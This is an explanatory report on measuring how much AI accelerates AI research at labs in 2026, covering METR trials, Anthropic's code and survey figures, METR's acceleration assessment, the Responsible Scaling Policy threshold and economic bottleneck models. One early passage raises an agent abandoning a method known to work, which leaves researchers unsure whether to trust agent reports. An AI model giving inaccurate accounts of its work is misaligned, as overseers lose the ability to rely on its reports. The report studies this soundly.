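Most of the eight underestimated the speed of change. Six expected AI mainly to assist people over the five years, without fully automating any significant task. One of them called a productivity improvement of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other two came closest, expecting agents that could write and run experiments from a plain-language description. Little more than two years later, OpenAI's agents finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

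One interview participant also asked about reliability. If an agent reports that a new design doesn't work, what should a researcher conclude, given that the design may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake? This problem arose when Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a method already known to work.

### Which explanations survive

How easily and quickly results can be checked explains more of the order of automation than any other factor. Training data also matters for communication, as do unwritten knowledge and the consequences of mistakes for serving code. Length matters mostly because longer tasks tend to have other difficulties. Compute matters most for large runs, where a single failed attempt is expensive, and it also limits how much a model can practise. The routine-task theory now holds only in a revised form, in which a task is easier to automate if someone can state what counts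 as success, even if nobody can state how to achieve it.

Almost all of this evidence is correlational. OpenAI published success rates for eight kinds of work, and it is easy to fit eight numbers with some combination of seven explanations. People also delegate tasks for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Anthropic's staff said that 44% of their work with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves.

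Labs also influence the order by choosing what to train their models on. Coding is easy to check and customers pay a great deal for it, and either reason could have led labs to concentrate on it.

Experiments that change only one feature of a task would be much stronger evidence. One of the few so far is Owen and Bye's trial with the SDPO paper, which showed that missing knowledge was not Fable 5's only problem. A lab could run a similar experiment on serving code by giving half of its agents thorough automated tests and the other half only the written instructions.

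## How much faster does AI make AI research today?

Three measures come closer than agents' success rates on research tasks to showing how much faster research as a whole is going. Output per researcher counts what people produce, such as lines of code. Self-reported uplift is people's own estimate of how much AI multiplies their output. The pace of model improvement is how quickly new models get better at a broad set of tests. Figures for all three exist for Anthropic, and they differ widely.

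| Measure | Figure for Anthropic in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output per engineer | 8 times as much merged code as in 2021–2024 | Counts all code equally, whatever it is worth |
| Self-reported uplift | 4x in March, about 12x by October | People misjudge how long work would take without AI |
| Pace of model improvement | About twice the earlier pace | Covers tasks that are easy to score, and AI is only one possible cause |

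The figures may be consistent, since a lab speeds up less than its staff do if they still have to wait for things such as experiments. But the first two also have biases that would make them too high even as estimates of how much individuals speed up.

### Programmers who felt faster

The most reliable way to measure uplift is to decide at random whether someone may use AI on a given task. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes a trial of this kind that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

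Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took 119 minutes with AI, but they thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of roughly 1.5.

One participant, Quentin Anthony, blamed the distraction of social media and the temptation to keep prompting the AI in the hope that it would solve the whole problem at once. METR's Nate Rush said the study couldn't explain why people misjudged the effect so badly.

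The measured slowdown is out of date, because the models are several generations old. The participants also knew their own code unusually well, so an assistant had less to contribute. Their misjudgment of their own speed matters more today, because most estimates of how much AI speeds up work at AI companies depend on people's own impressions.

METR then began a larger follow-up and presented new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and this skewed the results. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand.

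This can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for five of ten equally long tasks and doesn't affect the rest, saving 25% of the time overall. If a programmer holds back four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only 8%. Programmers who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long any one task took. METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment. The change in attitude is some evidence that the tools had become more useful, but people can also grow attached to a tool that saves effort without saving time.

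There is no published trial of this kind with researchers at a leading AI company. A company that ran one would risk falling behind other labs, because some of its staff would have to work without AI.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity rather than quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so staff have no direct reason to inflate the count.

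The number of lines of code can still rise for reasons that have little to do with progress. An agent may use forty lines where an engineer would have used fifteen. Agents also make code so easy to produce that people ask for programs they would never have written by hand, such as one that draws a single chart.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that even so the figure implies a large uplift. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good and as compact as before 2025, then applies several standard economic models. All of them put the uplift from coding agents alone above 2x. A simple model of this type shows how the reasoning works. If coding accounts for a share s of the value of a researcher's work, and the amount of code rises eightfold while the time spent on everything else stays the same, output rises by

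uplift = 8^s

The uplift is exactly 2 if s is one third and about 1.7 if s is one quarter. It also depends heavily on the assumed quality of the new code. If half of that code is worthless, the useful amount has risen only fourfold, and the uplift with s at one third falls to about 1.6. Kwa's note says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

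Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens to extra code after it is written. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that obvious mistakes didn't become more common per pull request. But developers told to double a number can do so partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and a useless change that breaks nothing may never be reversed.

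Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Some of the gap between activity and releases may be a delay, since a program begun this year may come out next year. Downloads also depend on how much software people want.

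An AI lab's finished work is mainly better models rather than more programs, so these results don't transfer directly. They do suggest that early measures of output, such as lines of code, rise much more than the amount of finished work.

### Asking researchers about their own uplift

In Anthropic's March 2026 survey of its research staff, 130 people reported a median uplift of 4x from AI. The survey covered only projects they would have taken on anyway, which removes one source of exaggeration.

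That condition can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher used to run four experiments in a five-day week, or one every 1.25 days. With AI, the same researcher runs six experiments a week and also makes 14 charts that would each have taken half a day by hand. Without AI, all of this would have taken 14.5 days, which suggests an uplift of 2.9x. But the researcher would never have made most of the charts by hand, and the uplift is 1.5x if we count only experiments. Such extra work is common. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work in which Claude helped them.

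People can still misjudge their own speed, however the question is worded. Few researchers at Anthropic still do similar work without AI, so respondents have to compare their current output with a guess at what they would produce without it. They may also think first of the tasks on which AI helped most and forget the hours they spent in meetings.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a literal 4x productivity gain would mean. Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having no AI but a technical staff that did everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking. The essay calls an uplift that large very unlikely and says anyone who believes in it should expect advanced AI much sooner.

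The bias in METR's 2025 trial was smaller than that. Dividing 4 by the trial's factor of 1.5 still leaves about 2.7. This isn't a proper correction, since the people, tools and questions were different, but misjudgment would have to be considerably worse at Anthropic than in the trial to explain the whole effect.

By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure came from interviews and informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual gains aren't the same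 as company-wide gains.

The rise from 4x to 12x also doesn't establish a trend, because the first figure is a median and the second is an average. A few enthusiasts can raise an average a lot. If nine people answer 3x and one answers 100x, the median is 3x and the average is 12.7x. People who get the most out of AI may also be the first to switch to the newest model.

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of surveys before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR's review objected that the supporting staff survey was too small and badly framed, and that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that the report considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might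 greatly speed up research before then. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence about the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the third measure, the pace at which models improve, comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

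Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on how efficiently its training methods used compute and data. It also shared staff numbers, records of which people had contributed to which advances, spending on agents, and forecasts for a future model. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff on topics agreed in advance, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR frequently. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

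In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

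Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but it is less clear why it would apply to all of the evidence on how much Anthropic has sped up.

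METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR considered a clear acceleration surprising, because improvements get harder to find over time and progress has depended heavily on growing compute. That makes its conclusion somewhat more credible than if it had come from people who expected an acceleration.

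### Two years of progress in one

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining the results of many benchmarks. Models released years apart are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, because old ones become too easy. The index makes such models comparable by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if it was never tested on the easy ones.

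METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies the model) had estimated 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae. The three unreleased models were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the last finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

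The unreleased models also help with a harder problem, distinguishing faster growth from a single jump. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year. If one unusually good model adds 15 points at once and growth then continues at the old pace, the index gains 30 points in the first year. It also gains 30 if the pace has doubled. The two cases differ only in the second year, when the total gain reaches 45 points after a single jump and 60 if the pace has doubled. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could be read as steady progress plus one jump with Claude Mythos, but that the internal models no longer fit that reading.

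Anthropic's own index had already shown a similar change in the spring, when its growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives reasons why this might not last. Mythos Preview apparently belonged to a new class of larger models, so the gain could have come from a one-time increase in size. Anthropic might also have focused on the benchmarks in its own index, which would raise its scores on them more than on independent tests. METR's later data weakens the first explanation more than the second, because the faster growth continued but METR still relied on Anthropic's version of the index.

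Data preparation can also create an apparent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits eight possible curves, including a straight line for constant progress, to several versions of the same data. One version fills in the gaps between record-setting models with straight lines. Without that step, a company that releases models more often can look as if it is improving faster. Choosing the date of the change after looking at the chart can also mislead, because some date will nearly always make the contrast look sharp.

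The increase was smaller, at 1.4 times, when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that AI has helped Anthropic more than it has helped competitors. Another is that Anthropic started from an unusually slow pace and has been catching up. METR lists the low growth of 2023–2025 as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. A third is that METR had no similar access to other companies' unreleased models. The 1.4 figure is probably a better guide to AI progress in general, and the 1.9 figure to progress inside Anthropic.

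Based on all the evidence it saw, including the redacted evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the index's confidence interval because that interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

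Because of that possibility, METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Labs can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster there than on work that requires judgment. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer tasks. The index could also understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact, and some of the company's growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months.

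Nobody can show that a rise from 150 to 160 on the index is the same amount of progress as a rise from 160 to 170. If points at the top of the scale are easier to gain, steady progress will look like acceleration. The index is still better than any single benchmark, because a flaw in one test has less effect on the total.

OpenAI's figures show a much smaller difference from the general trend. OpenAI reported that its index rose by 16.4 points a year, while Epoch AI found that the best score on Epoch's own index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the two scales are comparable, OpenAI's pace was only about 17% higher. This doesn't show that AI helps OpenAI less, because Epoch AI measured the best models from any company, including OpenAI, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past.

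### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A lab's models might improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI agents, most obviously more compute. METR had the figures to check whether training compute grew faster than before, and is confident that such growth didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but it had done so before October 2025 as well. If compute quadruples every year and each quadrupling adds about the same number of points to the index, compute contributes about the same amount each year. Compute would have had to grow much faster than before to double the pace.

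Outside estimates agree within their limited scope. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a rough estimate that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10²⁷ calculations, close to what the industry's long-term trend would predict. However, METR's published finding covers training compute and does not explicitly cover experiment compute.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have contributed to the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that these factors may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version.

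The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. On the simplest reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would be 1.2. AI would then make Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). The same calculation gives 1.2 times with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the total, and 2.1 times with its high figure of 3.

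The timing is a problem for this account. The faster growth began in about October 2025, when, according to METR, causes other than AI probably played a large part. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. For AI to account for most of the acceleration a year later, either the original causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew, or the total acceleration must have increased. Both are plausible, because a breakthrough gives a temporary boost and agents became much better during 2026. But we can't tell from the benchmark scores alone whether this happened or the original boost lasted longer than expected.

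METR's interviews support a large role for AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor, with some signs that they would soon matter more. This fits Anthropic's estimate that Claude collaborates on most of the company's work but leads only about a quarter of it. But the interviews have the same weakness as the surveys, since they rely on what people believe about their own work.

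The evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI is the main reason. Test scores can show a change in pace, but measuring AI's contribution requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. No company can serve as a comparison, because every leading lab uses AI in its research.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

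How close the figure is to 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety plans, has a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways the company can reach it. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to that.

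The other way is dramatically accelerated progress, which means making as much progress in one year as would take two years at the baseline pace. Several conditions apply:

- The baseline takes account of both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or compute.
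- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.
- The company can meet the threshold by expecting such a doubling as well as by observing one.

The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, so a survey result of 4x or 12x doesn't meet the threshold by itself.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed this report and a private version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration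 that was occurring", as KSL quotes it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold in July, Zinner reports. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic changed its position soon afterwards in its public offering documents. Zinner compared three versions. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

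The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that Anthropic doesn't believe that model has met the threshold, though the company is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's is about a single model, while the other is about where the company's research is heading. It also makes sense to base a safety rule on expectations, because a benchmark score appears only after a lab has done the research and trained the model. A company that waits for several scores to confirm a trend will act months late.

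Outsiders can't check this expectation because its basis is secret. As Zinner points out, the filing names no future models and doesn't give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts for a future model but couldn't publish them.

Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to limited measures. Zinner lists plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats from both people and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. The policy separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

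On November 5, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Anthropic also promised more on overall trends in the Mythos 5.2 system card. As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement from Anthropic that it had met the threshold, and the latest dated entry on its policy page was still the August risk report.

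### Ways to measure it better

Some improvements would take little effort. In its review of the February risk report, METR recommended larger staff surveys with more finely graded answers and more neutral framing. It also asked Anthropic to report leading indicators, which change before benchmark scores do. Surveys could further reduce misjudgment by asking people to predict how long a particular task will take and then comparing the prediction with the actual time.

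Another way to estimate the speedup is to study records of what agents do. One of METR's *Notes*, by Amy Deng, examines whether such records can put an upper limit on productivity gains, using 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code. If a person would have needed three hours for what an agent did in ten minutes, AI can't have saved more than about three hours. It may have saved much less, because the person might have found a shortcut or skipped the task. An upper limit could still rule out the largest self-reported figures.

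Another approach is to count discoveries instead of hours. In another of METR's notes, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush check public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have increased the rate of discovery. Discoveries are finished results, so counting them avoids the main problem with counting code. But a count gives minor and major results equal weight unless somebody judges their importance, and many of an AI lab's most valuable discoveries never become public.

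The strongest test would be a randomized trial inside a lab. A company could choose comparable research projects, give AI agents to a random half of the teams, and have people who don't know which teams used AI judge the results. This would measure how much AI helps with whole projects rather than single programming tasks. It would still miss any effect on the rest of the company, such as slower teams waiting for compute because faster teams are running more experiments.

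## Why does automating most tasks not speed up research by as much?

By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in the company's early years, but METR's best estimate for that autumn was that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Poor measurement explains some of this gap, but a gap would remain even if both figures were exact. Research needs several kinds of work, and the kinds that AI hasn't sped up take as long as ever. How much they limit the overall speedup depends on how much time they took originally and on whether researchers can replace some of that work with the kinds AI has sped up.

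### Amdahl's law

Computer designers ran into this problem in the 1960s. Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that several processors can share. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, the total speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). If processors can share 90% of a program's work, the program can run at most ten times as fast.

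The same arithmetic applies to a lab. In an invented example, a project takes 100 hours of researchers' time, and AI speeds up some parts of it more than others:

| Work | Hours without AI | Speed-up | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 10x | 5.0 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 3x | 6.7 |
| Analysis | 15 | 2x | 7.5 |
| Deciding what to do | 15 | none | 15.0 |
| Whole project | 100 | 2.9x | 34.2 |

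AI has sped up 85% of the work, most of it tenfold, but the project is only 2.9 times as fast. Deciding, the part AI hasn't sped up, has gone from 15% of the time to 44%. Making coding infinitely fast would save only the five hours it still takes, raising the overall speedup to about 3.4x. Doubling the speed of deciding would help more, raising it to 3.75x.

In its September report, OpenAI predicted that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

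### When fast work can replace slow work

Amdahl's law assumes that each task's share of the work is fixed, but researchers can change those shares. Suppose a team would once have spent a day arguing about which of three designs to build. If writing code takes almost no time, the team can build all three and see which works best, so it does more coding and spends less time deciding.

Economists describe how easily this can happen with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to deciding, the lab will do about σ% more coding relative to deciding. The general formula for the speed-up is

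total speed-up = (sum of w × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Here w is a task's original share of the time, s is its speed-up, and the sum covers all tasks. The formula assumes the lab divides its time between tasks as well as possible. When σ is close to 0, it gives almost the same answer as Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the exponent would involve dividing by zero, so we instead raise each s to the power w and multiply the results.

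For the invented lab at σ = 0.5, the four terms are 0.158 for coding, 0.115 for experiments, 0.106 for analysis and 0.150 for deciding. They add up to 0.530, and 0.530^(−2) is about 3.6. The table shows how much the answer depends on σ:

| σ | Total speed-up | Time spent coding | Time spent deciding | Total if coding were infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.9x | 15% | 44% | 3.4x |
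| 0.5 | 3.6x | 30% | 28% | 7.2x |
| 1 | 4.4x | 50% | 15% | No limit |
| 2 | 6.1x | 83% | 2% | No limit |

Below σ = 1, the slow tasks limit how much research can speed up, though the limit can be high. At σ = 1 or above there is no limit, because enough code can make up for any shortage of decisions. That is hard to believe of real research, at least in the extreme, because a lab that never chose between projects would not get far by writing more code.

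### What eight times as much code implies

Nobody has measured σ for AI research directly, but Kwa argues that the amount of code written at Anthropic limits what it could be. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI has sped up nothing else. If the proportions of the work were fixed, even infinitely fast coding could only double the pace of research, and researchers would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so on these assumptions σ can't be near 0.

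Kwa then works out how much faster coding must have become to explain the eightfold increase, and how much more productive researchers would be as a result:

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, extra code adds little, and researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become enormously faster, which would leave them much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up explains the increase, but researchers now spend most of their time coding. The effects cancel almost exactly when output rises about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to the eightfold increase here.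 σ would matter more if output rose twofold or fiftyfold.

Kwa doubts that coding at Anthropic is more than 23 times as fast, or that it takes up less than 17% of staff time, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where a mistake would be serious, and accounting for this lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although this estimate comes from only ten people and could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same were true at Anthropic, the uplift would be about 2x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x.

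The argument depends heavily on the assumption that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress. If they write a lot of code because it has become easy and enjoyable, eight times as much code is compatible with a much lower σ and a smaller uplift. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the share of time its researchers spend on coding now and the share they spent before. A fall from a half to about a sixth would suggest σ of around 0.5, and no change would suggest σ of around 1.

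### Faster researchers or more researchers?

Redwood Research distinguishes a serial 4x speed-up, in which everyone at a company works four times as fast, from a parallel one, in which the company has four times as many equally skilled people. The serial kind is worth much more. Suppose a team has to do ten experiments in order because each depends on the result of the last. People who think and write four times as fast will finish their own part of the work in a quarter of the time. Four times as many people still can't design the second experiment before the first has finished, and they also have to keep each other informed.

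Agents can both speed up steps that must happen in sequence and do more work in parallel. An agent that finds a bug in ten minutes instead of three hours shortens the sequence, while a hundred agents testing a hundred settings are more like extra staff. So although OpenAI has 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work, its researchers are not necessarily three or four times as fast.

Redwood Research also describes a third measure: how much longer a company's current work would take without AI. This exaggerates the benefit because it counts work that is worth doing only when it takes little time, such as charts that nobody would have made by hand. In the invented lab at σ = 1, researchers still spend half of their time coding but now produce ten times as much code. Producing a week's output by hand would take them about six weeks, but research is only 4.4 times as productive. In a real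 case at Anthropic in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend that long on it, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

### How much faster would researchers have to be to double progress?

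These definitions matter for a dispute between Redwood Research and Anthropic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a productivity uplift of about 4x, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40x. Redwood Research thinks a serial speed-up of about 5x would be enough. It reasons as follows:

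1. The pace of research is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "labour" is the serial speed-up and "compute" is the growth in experiment compute. If researchers become four times as fast and compute stays the same, research becomes about 2.15 times as fast.
2. Better methods account for about two thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast.
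3. For overall progress to double, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. That requires researchers to be about 5.3 times as fast.

The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would make the required speed-up about 21x or 3.7x, respectively. The higher figure is still only about half of Anthropic's 40x, which the formula gives only if the labour exponent is about 0.25.

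Anthropic didn't publish its calculation. It may have used a model with stronger bottlenecks or assumed that the real uplift is smaller than its survey results suggest. Redwood Research allows for the second possibility. It guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial speed-up of about 1.55x, which by Redwood's formula would make overall progress about 18% faster.

Redwood Research has the better case on the 40x figure, since it showed its calculations and its conclusion holds for a wide range of exponents. The formula also fits later evidence reasonably well. If AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by October, as METR's estimates suggest, the formula gives a serial speed-up of about 3.7x, which is possible, though far below the 12x that staff reported.

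### Weak links

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones study the same problem for whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They divide the production of goods, and then of ideas, into tasks that machines do and tasks that people do, and assume σ is below 1. As machines become more plentiful, output depends more and more on the tasks that still need people, so growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

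They connect this to an observation by the economist William Baumol. Farming became far more productive, but its share of the economy shrank because food became cheap, while industries that improved slowly took up a growing share. Similarly, when coding in the invented lab gets ten times faster, its share of the time falls if σ is below 1.

In their model, automating some research tasks once raises research output, but in the long run its growth rate returns to what it was, provided that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. To keep growth higher, a society has to keep automating, so that a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5, automating a tenth of the remaining tasks every year would have the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 23% a year, as long as there were plenty of machines for the automated tasks.

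Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The computer calculates very quickly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses data on US businesses since 1950 to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. It calculates that if firms had kept improving their machines but had never moved any more tasks from people to machines, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for the same tasks did little by themselves, because the other tasks held output back. The estimate is quite uncertain because it relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated each year,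 a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

They also find that a firm gains almost nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. If AI labs behave the same way, the tasks they have just handed to agents may not have contributed much yet.

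Bottlenecks could well limit AI research in the same way they have limited growth in the US economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better AI could speed up research less and less if agents can help with only some parts of it, for example because they lack research taste. But the history of the US economy is a poor guide to how quickly bottlenecks in an AI lab will disappear. Much of the economy's work is physical, and firms took decades to automate it, whereas agents at OpenAI roughly doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

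### When one bad step spoils the rest

The models so far deal with how much of each task gets done, but quality can also be a bottleneck. Imas traces this idea, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Economists call it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Once that seal failed, the flight would fail even if every other part worked perfectly.

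*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the quality of a final product as the qualities of its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a research project has four tasks and a researcher does each with a quality of 0.9. The result has a quality of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If AI did three of the tasks perfectly but the fourth with a quality of 0.3, the result would have a quality of only 0.3. Similarly, an experiment with flawless code can still be of little use if its comparison is badly chosen.

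Multiplication also means that it can be worth automating a task that AI does worse than the researcher. The researcher has a fixed amount of time, so handing over one task leaves more time for the others. Suppose AI is worse at coding than the researcher, with a quality of only 0.8, but the researcher uses the extra time to raise the other three tasks to 0.97. The result is 0.8 × 0.97³, or 0.73, which is better than before. This is why Gans and Goldfarb argue that we can't predict automation by comparing people and machines one task at a time. Automating several tasks together may also be worthwhile when automating any one of them alone would not be.

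The O-ring model describes some research better than other research. A flaw in the main training run can waste months of work, but a lab that tries a hundred small ideas can tolerate ninety failures if it notices them.

### Review and waiting

Anthropic has already run into one such bottleneck. As its staff began to produce more code, reviewing it became a new limit on the company's pace. If an engineer used to spend eight hours a week reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take 64 hours. The engineer would have to read less carefully, let the code wait or get help.

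Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer can help by catching bugs that people have missed. Whether it could replace human reviewers depends on how many of the bugs they catch would get past it.

Anthropic also says its staff now come up with far more projects, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue. This resembles the invented lab, where deciding takes up a growing share of the time, although Anthropic gives no figures.

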